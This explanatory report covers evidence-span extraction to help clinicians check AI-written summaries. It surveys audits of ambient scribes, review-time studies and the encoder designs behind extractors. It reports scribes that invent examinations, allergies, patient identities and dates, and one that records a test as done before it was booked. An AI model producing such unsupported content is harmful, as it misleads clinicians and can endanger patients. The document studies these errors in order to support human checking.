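# Evidence-span extraction for human checking of AI-written summaries

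## What an evidence span is and how a reviewer uses it

Evidence-span extraction helps people check summaries written by a language model, a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. People often use these models to turn a recorded medical visit into a one-page note, or years of a patient's record into a few paragraphs. Some of these summaries contain statements that the original document does not support, so a clinician who means to rely on one has to check it. An extraction system finds the passages of the document that are relevant to each statement in the summary and displays them beside it.

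The source is the document that the AI summarized. The query, a term borrowed from search engines, is the summary sentence or phrase that the reviewer is checking. An evidence span is a passage of the source that bears on the query, copied or highlighted verbatim.

### Locating and judging

In *Fast Evidence Extraction for Grounded Language Model Outputs*, Mani, Liang and Lipton (2024) split the checking of a sentence into two steps. The reviewer finds a relevant passage in the source, then judges from that passage whether the sentence is correct. They think finding the passage is probably the more cumbersome step when the source is long. They did not measure this, but simple arithmetic also suggests it.

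To judge a summary sentence, a reviewer reads only that sentence and the relevant source passage. If the two total forty words, this takes about ten seconds, whether the source is a page or a book. But finding the passage means searching the source until the right lines turn up, which may require going through all of it. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies and found that the average adult silently reads English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. He also reports an older estimate, by the reading researcher Carver, of 650 words a minute for scanning a text for particular words.

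The visit transcripts that Mani and colleagues worked with average 1,500 words. Patient records run far longer. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the words in all the earlier notes available when a patient arrived at the emergency departments of one American health system. The median was 1,735 words in 2006 and 58,662 in 2022, and by then nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. At the two speeds above, a single pass takes this long:

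| Source | Words | Reading | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of one visit | 1,500 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Median emergency chart, 2022 | 58,662 | 4.1 hours | 1.5 hours |
| A chart as long as *Moby Dick* | 206,052 | 14.4 hours | 5.3 hours |

Patterson and colleagues point out that an emergency physician often sees three or more new patients an hour. That leaves about twenty minutes for all the work on each one.

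A reviewer checking a twenty-sentence summary remembers parts of the source from one sentence to the next, so they don't reread all of it twenty times. Keyword search also helps when the summary keeps the source's wording, though summaries often change it. Even with shorter material, reviewers seem to take shortcuts. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), junior physicians read a patient's notes (median 2,971 words) and an AI-written summary of them (median 329 words), then scored the summary on nine qualities. They took a median of 10.93 minutes. Even if scoring took no time, they read about 300 words a minute, so some of them were probably skimming.

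An extraction system locates the evidence for the reviewer. Software can also try to judge whether that evidence supports the claim. The system in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) retrieves source sentences for each claim, then passes them to a language model for a verdict, which can be that the evidence is insufficient. Mani and colleagues deliberately leave the judging to a person.

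### What counts as evidence

Evidence extraction is mainly useful for abstractive summaries, which rephrase and condense the source. Most language-model summaries are of this kind. A single sentence in one may draw on several places in the source. *USB* (Krishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports that when people marked the evidence for summaries of Wikipedia articles, 27% of the summary sentences needed four or more source sentences. Extractive summaries copy their sentences from the source, so a plain text search finds where each one came from.

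Definitions of evidence differ on whether a span must support the summary. Krishna and colleagues ask for a minimal set of source sentences that together support every fact in the summary sentence. Mani and colleagues ask for spans with information relevant to the query, whether or not it agrees. In an example from *FEQA* (2020), a news story reports the death of the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898, and the machine's summary gives that date as the day she died. No passage supports that date of death, so a system that looks strictly for support should return nothing, while one that looks for relevance can show the line with the birth date, and the reviewer sees at once what went wrong.

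An evidence span must be copied exactly from the source, because a paraphrase would be more AI-written text for the reviewer to check. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) prompts the model to return the shortest meaningful pieces of the text, character for character, including any grammatical errors.

Some statements have no span. If a note records "no clubbing or cyanosis" (swollen fingertips or bluish skin) and nobody mentioned either during the visit, the evidence against the entry is the entire transcript. Mani and colleagues count this as a failure that may come from how they set up the task.

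### A worked example

Suppose a visit contains the nine utterances below. The doctor speaks the odd-numbered ones and the patient speaks the even-numbered ones. The note written afterwards includes the sentence "Heartburn from twice-daily ibuprofen; switch to paracetamol."

| No. | Utterance |
|---|---|
| 1 | Good morning. How was the drive in? |
| 2 | Slow. They are still digging up the bridge. |
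| 3 | And what can I do for you today? |
| 4 | I get this burning in my chest after the ibuprofen, and I take that morning and night. |
| 5 | That is heartburn, and the ibuprofen is causing it. |
| 6 | My sister gets heartburn too. She swears by cold milk. |
| 7 | Any trouble swallowing? |
| 8 | No, none. |
| 9 | Then stop the ibuprofen and take paracetamol instead. |

The correct evidence is utterances 4, 5 and 9: the dose, the cause and the switch. Suppose the system picks 4, 5 and 6, drawn to 6 by the word "heartburn". Precision is the share of what the system picked that is correct, here two out of three. Recall is the share of the correct evidence that the system picked, again two out of three. The F-score is their harmonic mean:

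F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × ⅔ × ⅔ ÷ (⅔ + ⅔) = ⅔

Counting words instead of utterances raises the F-score to 0.74, because utterance 4 is long. The F-score also doesn't show whether a system highlights too much or too little. A system that highlights all nine utterances has perfect recall and a precision of one third, while one that highlights only utterance 5 has perfect precision and a recall of one third. Both have an F-score of one half, but the first leaves the reviewer the entire conversation to read and the second leaves out most of the evidence.

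The two kinds of mistake also take the reviewer different amounts of work to fix. *GenAudit* (2024) instructs annotators to accept or reject each passage that the tool has linked to the sentence, then look in the source for support that the tool missed and mark it as new evidence. They then correct anything in the summary that the source contradicts, with as few changes as possible, and delete anything it does not support. In the example, rejecting utterance 6 takes a second. Finding the missing utterance 9 takes longer, because none of the linked passages mentions paracetamol and the reviewer has to search the transcript by hand.

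A system also scores lower on precision and recall when it finds good evidence that the annotators did not mark. If the doctor had repeated the advice at the door, for example, either utterance would have been good evidence. Mani and colleagues therefore add a measure they call human agreement, the share of examples in which a person finds the displayed evidence concise and complete enough.

### Supported, but not necessarily true

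Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, count a statement s as supported by a passage P if an ordinary listener would agree to "According to P, s". For example, "According to the transcript above, ibuprofen is giving the patient heartburn" passes this test, and it would still pass if the burning in fact came from the patient's heart, or if the patient had misremembered the dose. Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging whether a statement is true and leave the quality of the source to other measures. A check against evidence spans can therefore catch errors that the summary introduced, but not errors that were already in the source.

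Support comes in degrees. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) distinguishes sentences that a document supports explicitly from those it only implies. It separates both from fabricated sentences, which the document neither implies nor contradicts and outside knowledge does not support. Some sentences could fit more than one of these labels. For example, the note might read "advised to avoid anti-inflammatory drugs" when the doctor stopped ibuprofen, which is one such drug, but said nothing about the others. Two careful reviewers with the same perfect evidence could disagree about how to label that sentence.

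### How a machine finds the spans

Most extraction systems contain an encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other parts of the system can compare. A cross-encoder takes in the query and one source passage together and scores the pair. A dual encoder, or bi-encoder, encodes the query and the passage separately and then compares their vectors. The cross-encoder is usually more accurate because a model that encodes the two texts separately cannot explicitly capture how the words of one bear on the words of the other, as Vast, Morand and colleagues (2026) explain in *MICE*. However, a cross-encoder must run again for every pair and, as *NeoMME* (2026) notes, produces no document vectors to reuse.

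A cross-encoder makes 4,000 passes to compare a transcript of 200 utterances with a note of 20 sentences. A dual encoder makes 220, and since it can store the 200 source vectors in advance, each new query needs only one pass and some fast comparisons. The difference grows with the size of the collection. Reimers and Gurevych (2019) calculated in *Sentence-BERT* that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take about 50 million joint passes, or about 65 hours on the hardware of the time. Encoding all 10,000 sentences once took about five seconds.

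The speed comes largely from storing the document vectors in advance. Vast and colleagues timed a cross-encoder against ColBERT, a relative of the dual encoder that keeps one vector per word or word fragment, using the same underlying network in both. When ColBERT had to encode the documents during the search, it was slightly slower than the cross-encoder, at 257 documents a second against 267. With stored vectors it reached 982. Encoding the query and source separately would gain little if each source were used for only one query, but it is more useful for checking a summary, because every sentence in the summary is a query on the same source. Mani and colleagues built three extractors that differ in how early they combine the query and the source, and two of them can reuse stored source vectors.

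Speed can be measured as latency, the wait between a request and its answer, or as throughput, the number of requests a system handles per unit of time. When a machine takes one request at a time, either figure determines the other. *DualView* (2026) measured a large cross-encoder at 21.8 milliseconds per query, or 46 queries a second, and a dual encoder at 3.1 milliseconds, or 327 queries a second. This relationship doesn't hold with batches, because a machine that processes 128 documents together handles more of them per second but returns nothing until the whole batch is done. Speed also depends on model size, and a small cross-encoder in the same comparison took only 3.7 milliseconds.

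### Machine time and human time, span accuracy and reviewer accuracy

All of these figures measure machine time, which is how long the spans take to appear. Human time is how long the reviewer takes to finish the check, usually minutes. Saving twenty milliseconds per query matters to whoever pays for the servers, but a reviewer will not notice it. A reviewer would notice if each query took three seconds, because twenty queries would add a minute of waiting.

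A faster extractor does not necessarily make checking faster, so researchers need to time the reviewers. Mani and colleagues asked two clinicians to verify some notes with their tool and some without. One estimated that the tool cut a review from five minutes to one, and the other estimated a saving of one to two minutes per note. Mani and colleagues say that these impressions are not a rigorous clinical study. Neither clinician's published comments include a count of errors caught.

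Such a count would measure reviewer accuracy, meaning how many wrong statements the reviewer catches and how many right ones the reviewer leaves alone. Precision, recall and human agreement all describe the spans, and good spans do not guarantee a good verdict. If the note in the example had read "switch to naproxen", the system could display utterances 4, 5 and 9 and score perfectly, yet a tired reviewer might see three highlighted lines about ibuprofen and heartburn, recognise the visit, and approve the sentence. This is overreliance, accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. A reviewer can also ignore poor spans and get everything right by reading the transcript, though this takes longer.

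People do let errors through in this way, at least when they judge a summary as a whole. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) took four collections of summaries that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful to their source, and had five language models judge each sentence separately. In 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection, all five models judged at least one sentence unfaithful. An annotator checked 78 of those sentences against the source and found 61 unfaithful. The human labels tended to follow the average quality of the sentences, although one unfaithful sentence should have been enough for a summary to be labelled unfaithful. Checking a summary one sentence at a time, as evidence spans encourage a reviewer to do, ought to help. But Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency within single sentences, where people had passed some sentences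 that contained an unsupported claim. The naproxen sentence has this kind of error, since the heartburn and the ibuprofen are right and only the new drug is wrong.

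## How much checking AI-written clinical notes demand

One argument for evidence extraction is that AI-written notes contain too many errors and take too long to check for clinicians to review them unaided. Researchers have counted the errors in some detail, but they have rarely measured how long checking takes, and they know even less about how many errors busy clinicians miss.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

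Many AI-written notes come from ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft a note for the clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. They collected most of the notes in August 2026. Their employer, Composo, sells tools for evaluating AI. They used none of its products in the audit, but the company stands to gain if buyers think scribes need evaluating.

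The team ran the same 142 consultations through all three products. Fifty-seven were British general-practice consultations between real clinicians and actors, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The team wrote the other 40 itself and put deliberate traps in 30 of them. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, in two templates, which brought the total to 565 notes.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, then went through every note twelve times. On eleven passes it looked for one kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose or a confusion of left and right, and on the twelfth it looked for anything else. This produced 13,678 candidate errors, of which the same model discarded 7,780 as unimportant. The remaining 5,898 went to two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5. Each received the full note and the full transcript, with instructions to reject the candidate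 if there was any defensible way to do so. When the two disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. This left 618 candidates.

Those 618 findings include duplicates, because several passes could report the same mistake. One way of grouping them gives about 265 distinct errors, and another gives between 352 and 529. Counting notes instead of findings avoids this problem. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) contain at least one verified failure. The scribes had no patient records to draw on, so they invented some identities and dates, which might not happen in a clinic where the software already has the patient's name and the date. Excluding these mistakes lowers the figure to 24.8%. The trap consultations did not inflate the failure rate, since 18.3% of their notes failed, compared with 43.4% of the notes on the British recordings.

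Two clinicians then judged samples of the candidates without knowing which had passed verification. The first, a physician who designed and co-wrote the audit, upheld 20 of 21 verified findings. The second, who had no other part in the study, upheld 12 of 12. But the clinicians also accepted as real errors all 13 sampled candidates that the models had rated important but rejected. In total, they accepted 45 of 46 items. Perhaps nearly all the candidates were real, or perhaps clinicians tend to agree when shown a flagged error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which, since they planted no false candidates among the items.

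### Where the errors are

The five largest groups of findings were these:

| Kind of error | Findings | Distinct errors (approx.) | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Spoken diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | A |
| Vague timing turned into a date | 44 | 20 | 17 | B, C |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | 13 | 10 | B, C |

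Some of the medication errors are dangerous. One clinician prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that dose. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen the patient took for menstrual cramps. When a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, Scribe B recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack.

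These errors take different amounts of work to catch. A clinician who has just finished a telephone call knows that no physical examination took place and can delete the invented one without opening the transcript. The halved dose is harder to catch because the clinician has to remember the exact instruction or look it up. An invented date is easy to overlook because it looks like careful record-keeping. Fox and colleagues expect clinicians to miss such dates but did not test this.

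They advise clinicians to concentrate on allergies and medication, examinations recorded as performed, the patient's identity, the diagnosis, and plans recorded as already carried out. Scribe C, for instance, recorded a heart tracing as done before the clinic had booked it. This would be quicker than checking everything, but the corresponding groups contain only 345 of the 618 findings, so a clinician who checked nothing else would miss more than 40% of them.

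### How the standard changes the count

The 31.3% depends heavily on the instruction to reject anything defensible. To measure this effect, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidates, changing only the review instruction.

The strict instruction told the model to reject a candidate whenever it was uncertain, and to excuse paraphrases, documentation conventions, justified clinical inferences and anything clinically immaterial. The lenient instruction told the model to act as an informal reviewer about to sign off the note, and asked, "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?" An error counted if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

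| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates verified | Share verified | Notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with the tiebreak, strict | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The change is so large because the two instructions set different tests. A candidate can be accurate and still fail the strict test if the mistake is trivial or defensible as normal practice. The clearest example is text under the wrong heading, where the strict panel verified 4.3% of the candidates in the sample and the lenient reviewer verified 88.5% of the same ones. Dose errors are less open to dispute, and the strict panel verified them more often than any other kind across the whole audit. All 902 candidates on which Claude Opus 5 changed its verdict went from rejected to accepted.

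The strict panel verified 1.2 findings per note and the lenient reviewer 8.9, with some duplicates in both counts. Fox and colleagues treat neither figure as the true rate, and how much a clinician has to correct depends on which standard is used. The lenient standard is probably closer to how clinicians read, since both clinicians in the blind check accepted candidates that the strict panel had rejected. Under the lenient standard, almost every note needs some correction.

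Clinicians also disagree about what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### One unsupported sentence in 68

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted sentences instead of notes. They used a language model to write 450 notes from 25 mock consultations, under 18 variations of the prompt and workflow. Two doctors checked each of the 12,999 sentences against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found 191 sentences (1.47%) that the transcript did not support. They classed 84 of these as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment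 if left uncorrected. Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI in London, and the three-scribe audit describes their study as vendor-affiliated.

As an illustration, suppose a note has 70 sentences and this rate applies to it. The expected number of unsupported sentences is

70 × 0.0147 ≈ 1.03

so the reviewer has roughly one bad sentence to find among 69 good ones. The reviewer doesn't know in advance that there is exactly one. If errors fell independently, about 35% of such notes would contain none and the rest would contain one or more, so the reviewer would have to read to the end every time. Real errors tend to cluster, which leaves more notes clean: in the three-scribe audit, the median note had no verified findings and the worst had 18. The notes that Asgari and colleagues studied were also much shorter than 70 sentences. They averaged 29 sentences, with 0.42 of an unsupported sentence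 each.

The 1.47% is an average over good and bad set-ups. In one experiment, the model broke the transcript into separate facts before writing the note. The 25 notes it produced contained 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. One of the better prompts produced a single major hallucination in 25 notes. Published rates vary even more widely, from 1.47% in this study to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation.

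Omissions add to the work. The doctors found 286 major ones, more than three times the number of major hallucinations. A reviewer can find unsupported sentences by starting from the note, but to be sure of catching omissions without software, the reviewer has to read the whole transcript, which averaged 110 sentences in this study.

Physicians who use scribes with real patients also report errors. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at the University of California, Davis to rate 356 draft notes of their own visits. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In 5.3% they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. They had no concerns about 68% of the notes. The remaining 32% is close to the 31.3% in the three-scribe audit, but the methods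 differ so much that the match may be a coincidence. In an outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those staff said the hallucinations were frequent.

### How long it takes to review a draft

Neither of the scribe studies that counted errors note by note measured how long physicians took to review a note before signing it. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of documents.

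*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital, which had helped to develop the software. Of the 21 physicians randomised, 17 completed the work. For each of six simulated patient records, they produced a discharge summary and then a referral. Eight physicians corrected AI drafts, while the other nine filled in a template themselves and could copy and paste from the record.

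Physicians with AI drafts finished a summary 59.4 seconds sooner on average (95% confidence interval: 150.6 seconds sooner to 31.7 seconds later) and a referral 52.9 seconds later (7.0 seconds sooner to 112.9 seconds later). Neither difference is statistically significant. By the trial's estimates, physicians without a draft needed about 446 seconds for a summary and 170 for a referral. Producing and correcting an AI draft therefore took around six and a half minutes for a summary and just under four for a referral.

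The order of the tasks may explain why drafts did worse on referrals. The physicians started the referral just after writing a summary of the same record, so they already knew what was in it. Writing the referral by hand took less than three minutes, which left little time to save, and those with a draft still had to read it.

Specialists who did not know the origin of each document rated the corrected drafts above the handwritten documents on most measures, and the uncorrected drafts lowest. Reviewing was therefore worthwhile, even though the time saving is uncertain. With 17 physicians, the trial was too small to rule out a saving of two and a half minutes per summary. It also used a small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, in early 2025. A better model would leave less to correct, but physicians would still have as much to read.

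A second pilot suggests that reading makes up more of the work of checking than editing does. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-written reports on how well patients were keeping to their treatment. Each part of a report appeared next to a chart of the patient's data so that the physician could check it. The physicians changed about 8.3% of the content and found no serious safety problems. But their average rating for time saved was 4.79, which is not significantly different from 5, the rating for no difference from writing the report by hand.

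Zhang and colleagues call this an accountability paradox. A physician responsible for every line has to verify every line, so a more accurate draft doesn't shorten the review. This explanation is plausible but untested, because all three physicians had full responsibility. The evidence on time is also weak. It consists of questionnaire scores, and the physicians disagreed, with one averaging 4.00 and another 5.38.

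Researchers have better timing data on AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies in a working record system. Physicians with access to AI drafts spent significantly more time reading, took just as long to reply, and sent longer replies. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

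Clinicians can ignore an AI-drafted reply to a patient, and they usually do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. Reviewing an AI scribe's note is harder to avoid if the note is going into the patient's record.

Clinicians' impressions of time saved can also mislead. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts had reduced their burden. This is a reason for caution about users' own estimates, including the two clinicians' estimates for evidence extraction.

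### What reviewers miss

Review times are of little use if the reviewer misses the errors. In the clearest experiment on this, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

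A clinician checking a note took part in the conversation it describes and can often compare the note with a transcript, whereas the radiologists had to form an opinion about an ambiguous image. The radiologists also received wrong suggestions 12 times in 40, a far higher rate than that of the unsupported sentences Asgari and colleagues found. The experiment shows that experts can follow confident wrong advice, but its figures don't apply to clinical notes.

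In a second 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. This doesn't establish that the clinicians missed three quarters of the bad notes, because the automated reviewer may have applied a stricter standard. The re-review of the three scribes' notes shows how much difference that can make. Bergman and all the co-authors work for the company whose product they evaluated.

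Editing records give only a rough idea of how carefully physicians check AI-written notes. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-written notes unedited. They may not have read some of those notes properly, but an accurate note needs no editing, and a physician can change a few words without noticing a wrong dose elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues propose tracking unedited notes over time as a sign that physicians may be paying less attention. Fox and colleagues report that participants at a workshop run by the British medicines regulator worried that clinicians may check less as a product proves reliable.

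### The duty to review

The rules rely heavily on the person who signs the note. According to Fox and colleagues, British guidance from July 2026 does not class a scribe as a medical device if it summarises a consultation for a clinician to review, and that review is the reason. NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and to audit their own notes. It sets no standard for measuring that rate, so two suppliers with equally good products could report very different figures. In the United States, physicians keep full liability when they use AI tools, according to a legal review that Zhang and colleagues cite.

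### Is unaided checking intractable?

People can clearly check the note from a single visit. The doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues checked 450 notes against transcripts in both directions, with two doctors on every sentence. The obstacle is time. At about six minutes per transcript, a clinician with twenty visits a day would need two hours just to read each one once. Clinicians can save much of that time by relying on memory, but they will miss an unknown number of errors. The Kyoto trial and the message studies suggest that review can use up much or all of the time that a draft saves, which makes drafts less useful.

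"Intractable" better describes checking a summary of a long patient record. Reading the record can take hours, and the physician has no memory of the patient's visits to other doctors. But this conclusion comes from reading speeds and word counts. None of the trials above timed anyone checking a summary against a record of that length.

Both sides of the argument still rely on untested assumptions about how well clinicians catch errors at their normal working speed. Fox and colleagues suggest testing this directly by giving clinicians the notes from the audit, having them review at a realistic pace, and counting how many of the verified failures they find.

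## Evidence extraction as question answering: three architectures built for speed

Mani and colleagues work at Abridge, an American company whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded visits. A clinician may want evidence for any line of a note, so the team needed an extractor that could search a long transcript repeatedly without making the clinician wait. They treated the task as a harder form of extractive question answering, in which a system answers a question by selecting words from a given text. Researchers had already collected large datasets for question answering and found ways to speed up the networks, but they had much less labelled data for evidence extraction.

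### A summary sentence in place of a question

Evidence extraction can be framed as question answering, with the summary sentence as the question, the source as the passage, and the evidence as the answer. In the ibuprofen visit from the worked example, a question-answering system given "What should the patient take instead of ibuprofen?" should pick out the word "paracetamol" in utterance 9. An evidence extractor given the note's sentence "Heartburn from twice-daily ibuprofen; switch to paracetamol" should pick out utterances 4, 5 and 9.

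Evidence extraction resembles question answering only loosely, because an answer usually sits in one place and evidence can be scattered. *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 6,862 visits from Abridge, apparently the same one that Mani and colleagues used. Annotators had marked the utterances that supported each sentence of each note. The most common number of supporting utterances was one, but the average was 3.84. When several utterances supported a sentence, they were consecutive in 82% of cases and separated by other talk in the rest.

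More than one passage can also support the same statement. In an example from Mani and colleagues, the note tells the patient to continue with a lower dose of Trulicity, a diabetes drug, if this eases the symptoms. The annotators marked the doctor's suggestion to alternate two doses and see how the patient felt, while the model picked a passage where the doctor decided to change the dose to 0.75 mg. Either passage would help a reviewer, but only the marked one counts as correct.

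A summary sentence also already contains an answer, which may be wrong. If the note said "switch to naproxen", the extractor would have to find utterance 9 despite the wrong drug name. The question "What should the patient take instead?" avoids this problem because it doesn't include a drug name.

### A separate score for each utterance

Many question-answering systems output two positions, the start and the end of the answer, but no single stretch of the ibuprofen visit matches the correct evidence. Utterances 4 to 9 include the sister's heartburn and the question about swallowing, so half of that stretch is irrelevant. Utterances 4 and 5 alone leave out the switch to paracetamol.

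A system cannot feasibly score every possible set of utterances in a long conversation to find the best one. Nine utterances form 512 possible sets, but 150 form about 10⁴⁵.

Mani and colleagues score each utterance instead. The network produces a number x for each one, its logit, and the sigmoid function turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The system selects every utterance that scores above a threshold. Mani and colleagues set the threshold by cross-validation, testing values on labelled examples that the network did not see in training.

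The more familiar softmax function would divide a total of 1 among the utterances, so one score could rise only if others fell. Suppose the network gives each relevant utterance a logit of 3 and each irrelevant one a logit of −4. If one utterance in nine is relevant, softmax scores it 0.99. If three are relevant, each scores 0.33, although none of them has become worse evidence. If none is relevant, all nine score 0.11. The sigmoid scores are the same in all three cases: 0.95 for a relevant utterance and 0.02 for an irrelevant one. The system can therefore select three utterances, one, or none when the note contains something that nobody discussed.

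Mani and colleagues also trained one version that selects a start and an end point, and it did slightly worse.

### Where the query meets the source

All three architectures use the RoBERTa encoder, which comes in 12-layer and 24-layer versions. RoBERTa splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens in the input. By the last layer, the vector for "that" in "I take that morning and night" can reflect the ibuprofen mentioned earlier in the utterance. RoBERTa also puts a special marker in front of the text, and the marker's final vector can represent the whole input.

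RoBERTa accepts about 500 tokens at a time, and a typical transcript is several times longer. Mani and colleagues therefore feed in one utterance at a time, or one sentence at a time when the source is an article. This also reduces computation, because attention compares every token with every other. A single input of 2,000 tokens would need 4 million comparisons in each layer, while splitting it into 150 equal pieces reduces that to about 27,000.

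EarlyFusion joins the query to each utterance before encoding. For the heartburn sentence, the first input is that sentence followed by "Good morning. How was the drive in?", the second is the same sentence followed by the patient's reply, and so on through the transcript. Each pair goes through the whole encoder, and the system keeps the marker's final vector. Because the tokens of the query and the utterance attend to each other in every layer, the network has many chances to connect "twice-daily" with "morning and night". But every vector depends on the query, so the system has to encode every utterance again for the next sentence of the note.

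LateFusion encodes each utterance separately and stores the marker's vector. It also encodes the query separately as one vector and places a copy beside each stored utterance vector. For each new query, it encodes only the query sentence and reuses the stored utterance vectors. The drawback is that the encoder never processes query and source tokens together. It has to compress utterance 4 into a single vector before the query is available, so it can't tailor that vector to whether the reviewer is checking the burning, the drug or the dose.

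MidFusion also encodes the query and the utterances separately, but it stores a vector for every token in each utterance. When a query arrives, the system encodes it, joins its token vectors to those of each utterance, and runs each joined sequence through one more transformer layer. It then averages the resulting vectors into one. The added layer lets "twice-daily" attend directly to "morning" and "night", but this happens in only that one layer, after both texts have been encoded.

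At this point each architecture has one vector per utterance, which combines the utterance with the query. These vectors don't reflect the rest of the conversation, and people rarely speak in self-contained sentences. "No, none" in utterance 8 is evidence for "denies trouble swallowing" only because of the question before it. All three systems therefore pass the sequence of vectors through an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what it has read. A final layer turns each LSTM output into a logit. Mani and colleagues say this context helps with pronouns and with evidence in separate parts of the document.

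Earlier work on medical conversations supports this. Krishna, Khosla and colleagues trained networks to predict which utterances a note would draw on. A network that classified each utterance separately reached an F-score of 32.9, and one that also ran an LSTM across the utterances reached 39.6. In *Towards an Automated SOAP Note* (2020), adding the same kind of component raised the F-score by six to seven points in assigning utterances to the sections of a note.

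Mani and colleagues also tried a transformer in place of the LSTM and concluded that the LSTM seemed to do better. Their results on Wikipedia articles are mixed. The LSTM was ahead by 0.7 points in EarlyFusion and 2.3 in MidFusion, but the transformer was ahead by 2.9 in LateFusion. Perhaps LateFusion benefits from a stronger final stage because it compares the query with the source only there.

### Earlier ways to delay the meeting

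EarlyFusion is a cross-encoder with an LSTM on top, and LateFusion is a dual encoder with an LSTM on top. In *Poly-encoders*, Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) timed the two basic designs at choosing the next line of a chat from 1,000 candidates. The dual encoder took 19 milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU), and the cross-encoder took 2.6 seconds. They then built an intermediate design, the Poly-encoder. It stores one vector per candidate line but condenses the conversation into as many as 360 vectors, which it weights using each candidate's vector. The largest version took 57 milliseconds and was more accurate than the dual encoder on every task they tried.

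The system most similar to MidFusion is DC-BERT (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2020), which ranks documents by their relevance to a question. It encodes all the documents in advance with BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, and stores the token vectors. It then encodes the question once and joins it to each document in a single transformer layer. MidFusion's design is nearly the same, although Mani and colleagues do not cite DC-BERT. MidFusion adds the LSTM and selects sentences within one document instead of ranking many.

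DC-BERT ranked documents ten times as fast as a full cross-encoder, and the answers drawn from those documents were about 2% less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its joint layer with a simpler linear one, the system became 44 times as fast as the cross-encoder, but the share of questions with an answer in the top ten documents fell from 63.5% to 57.3%.

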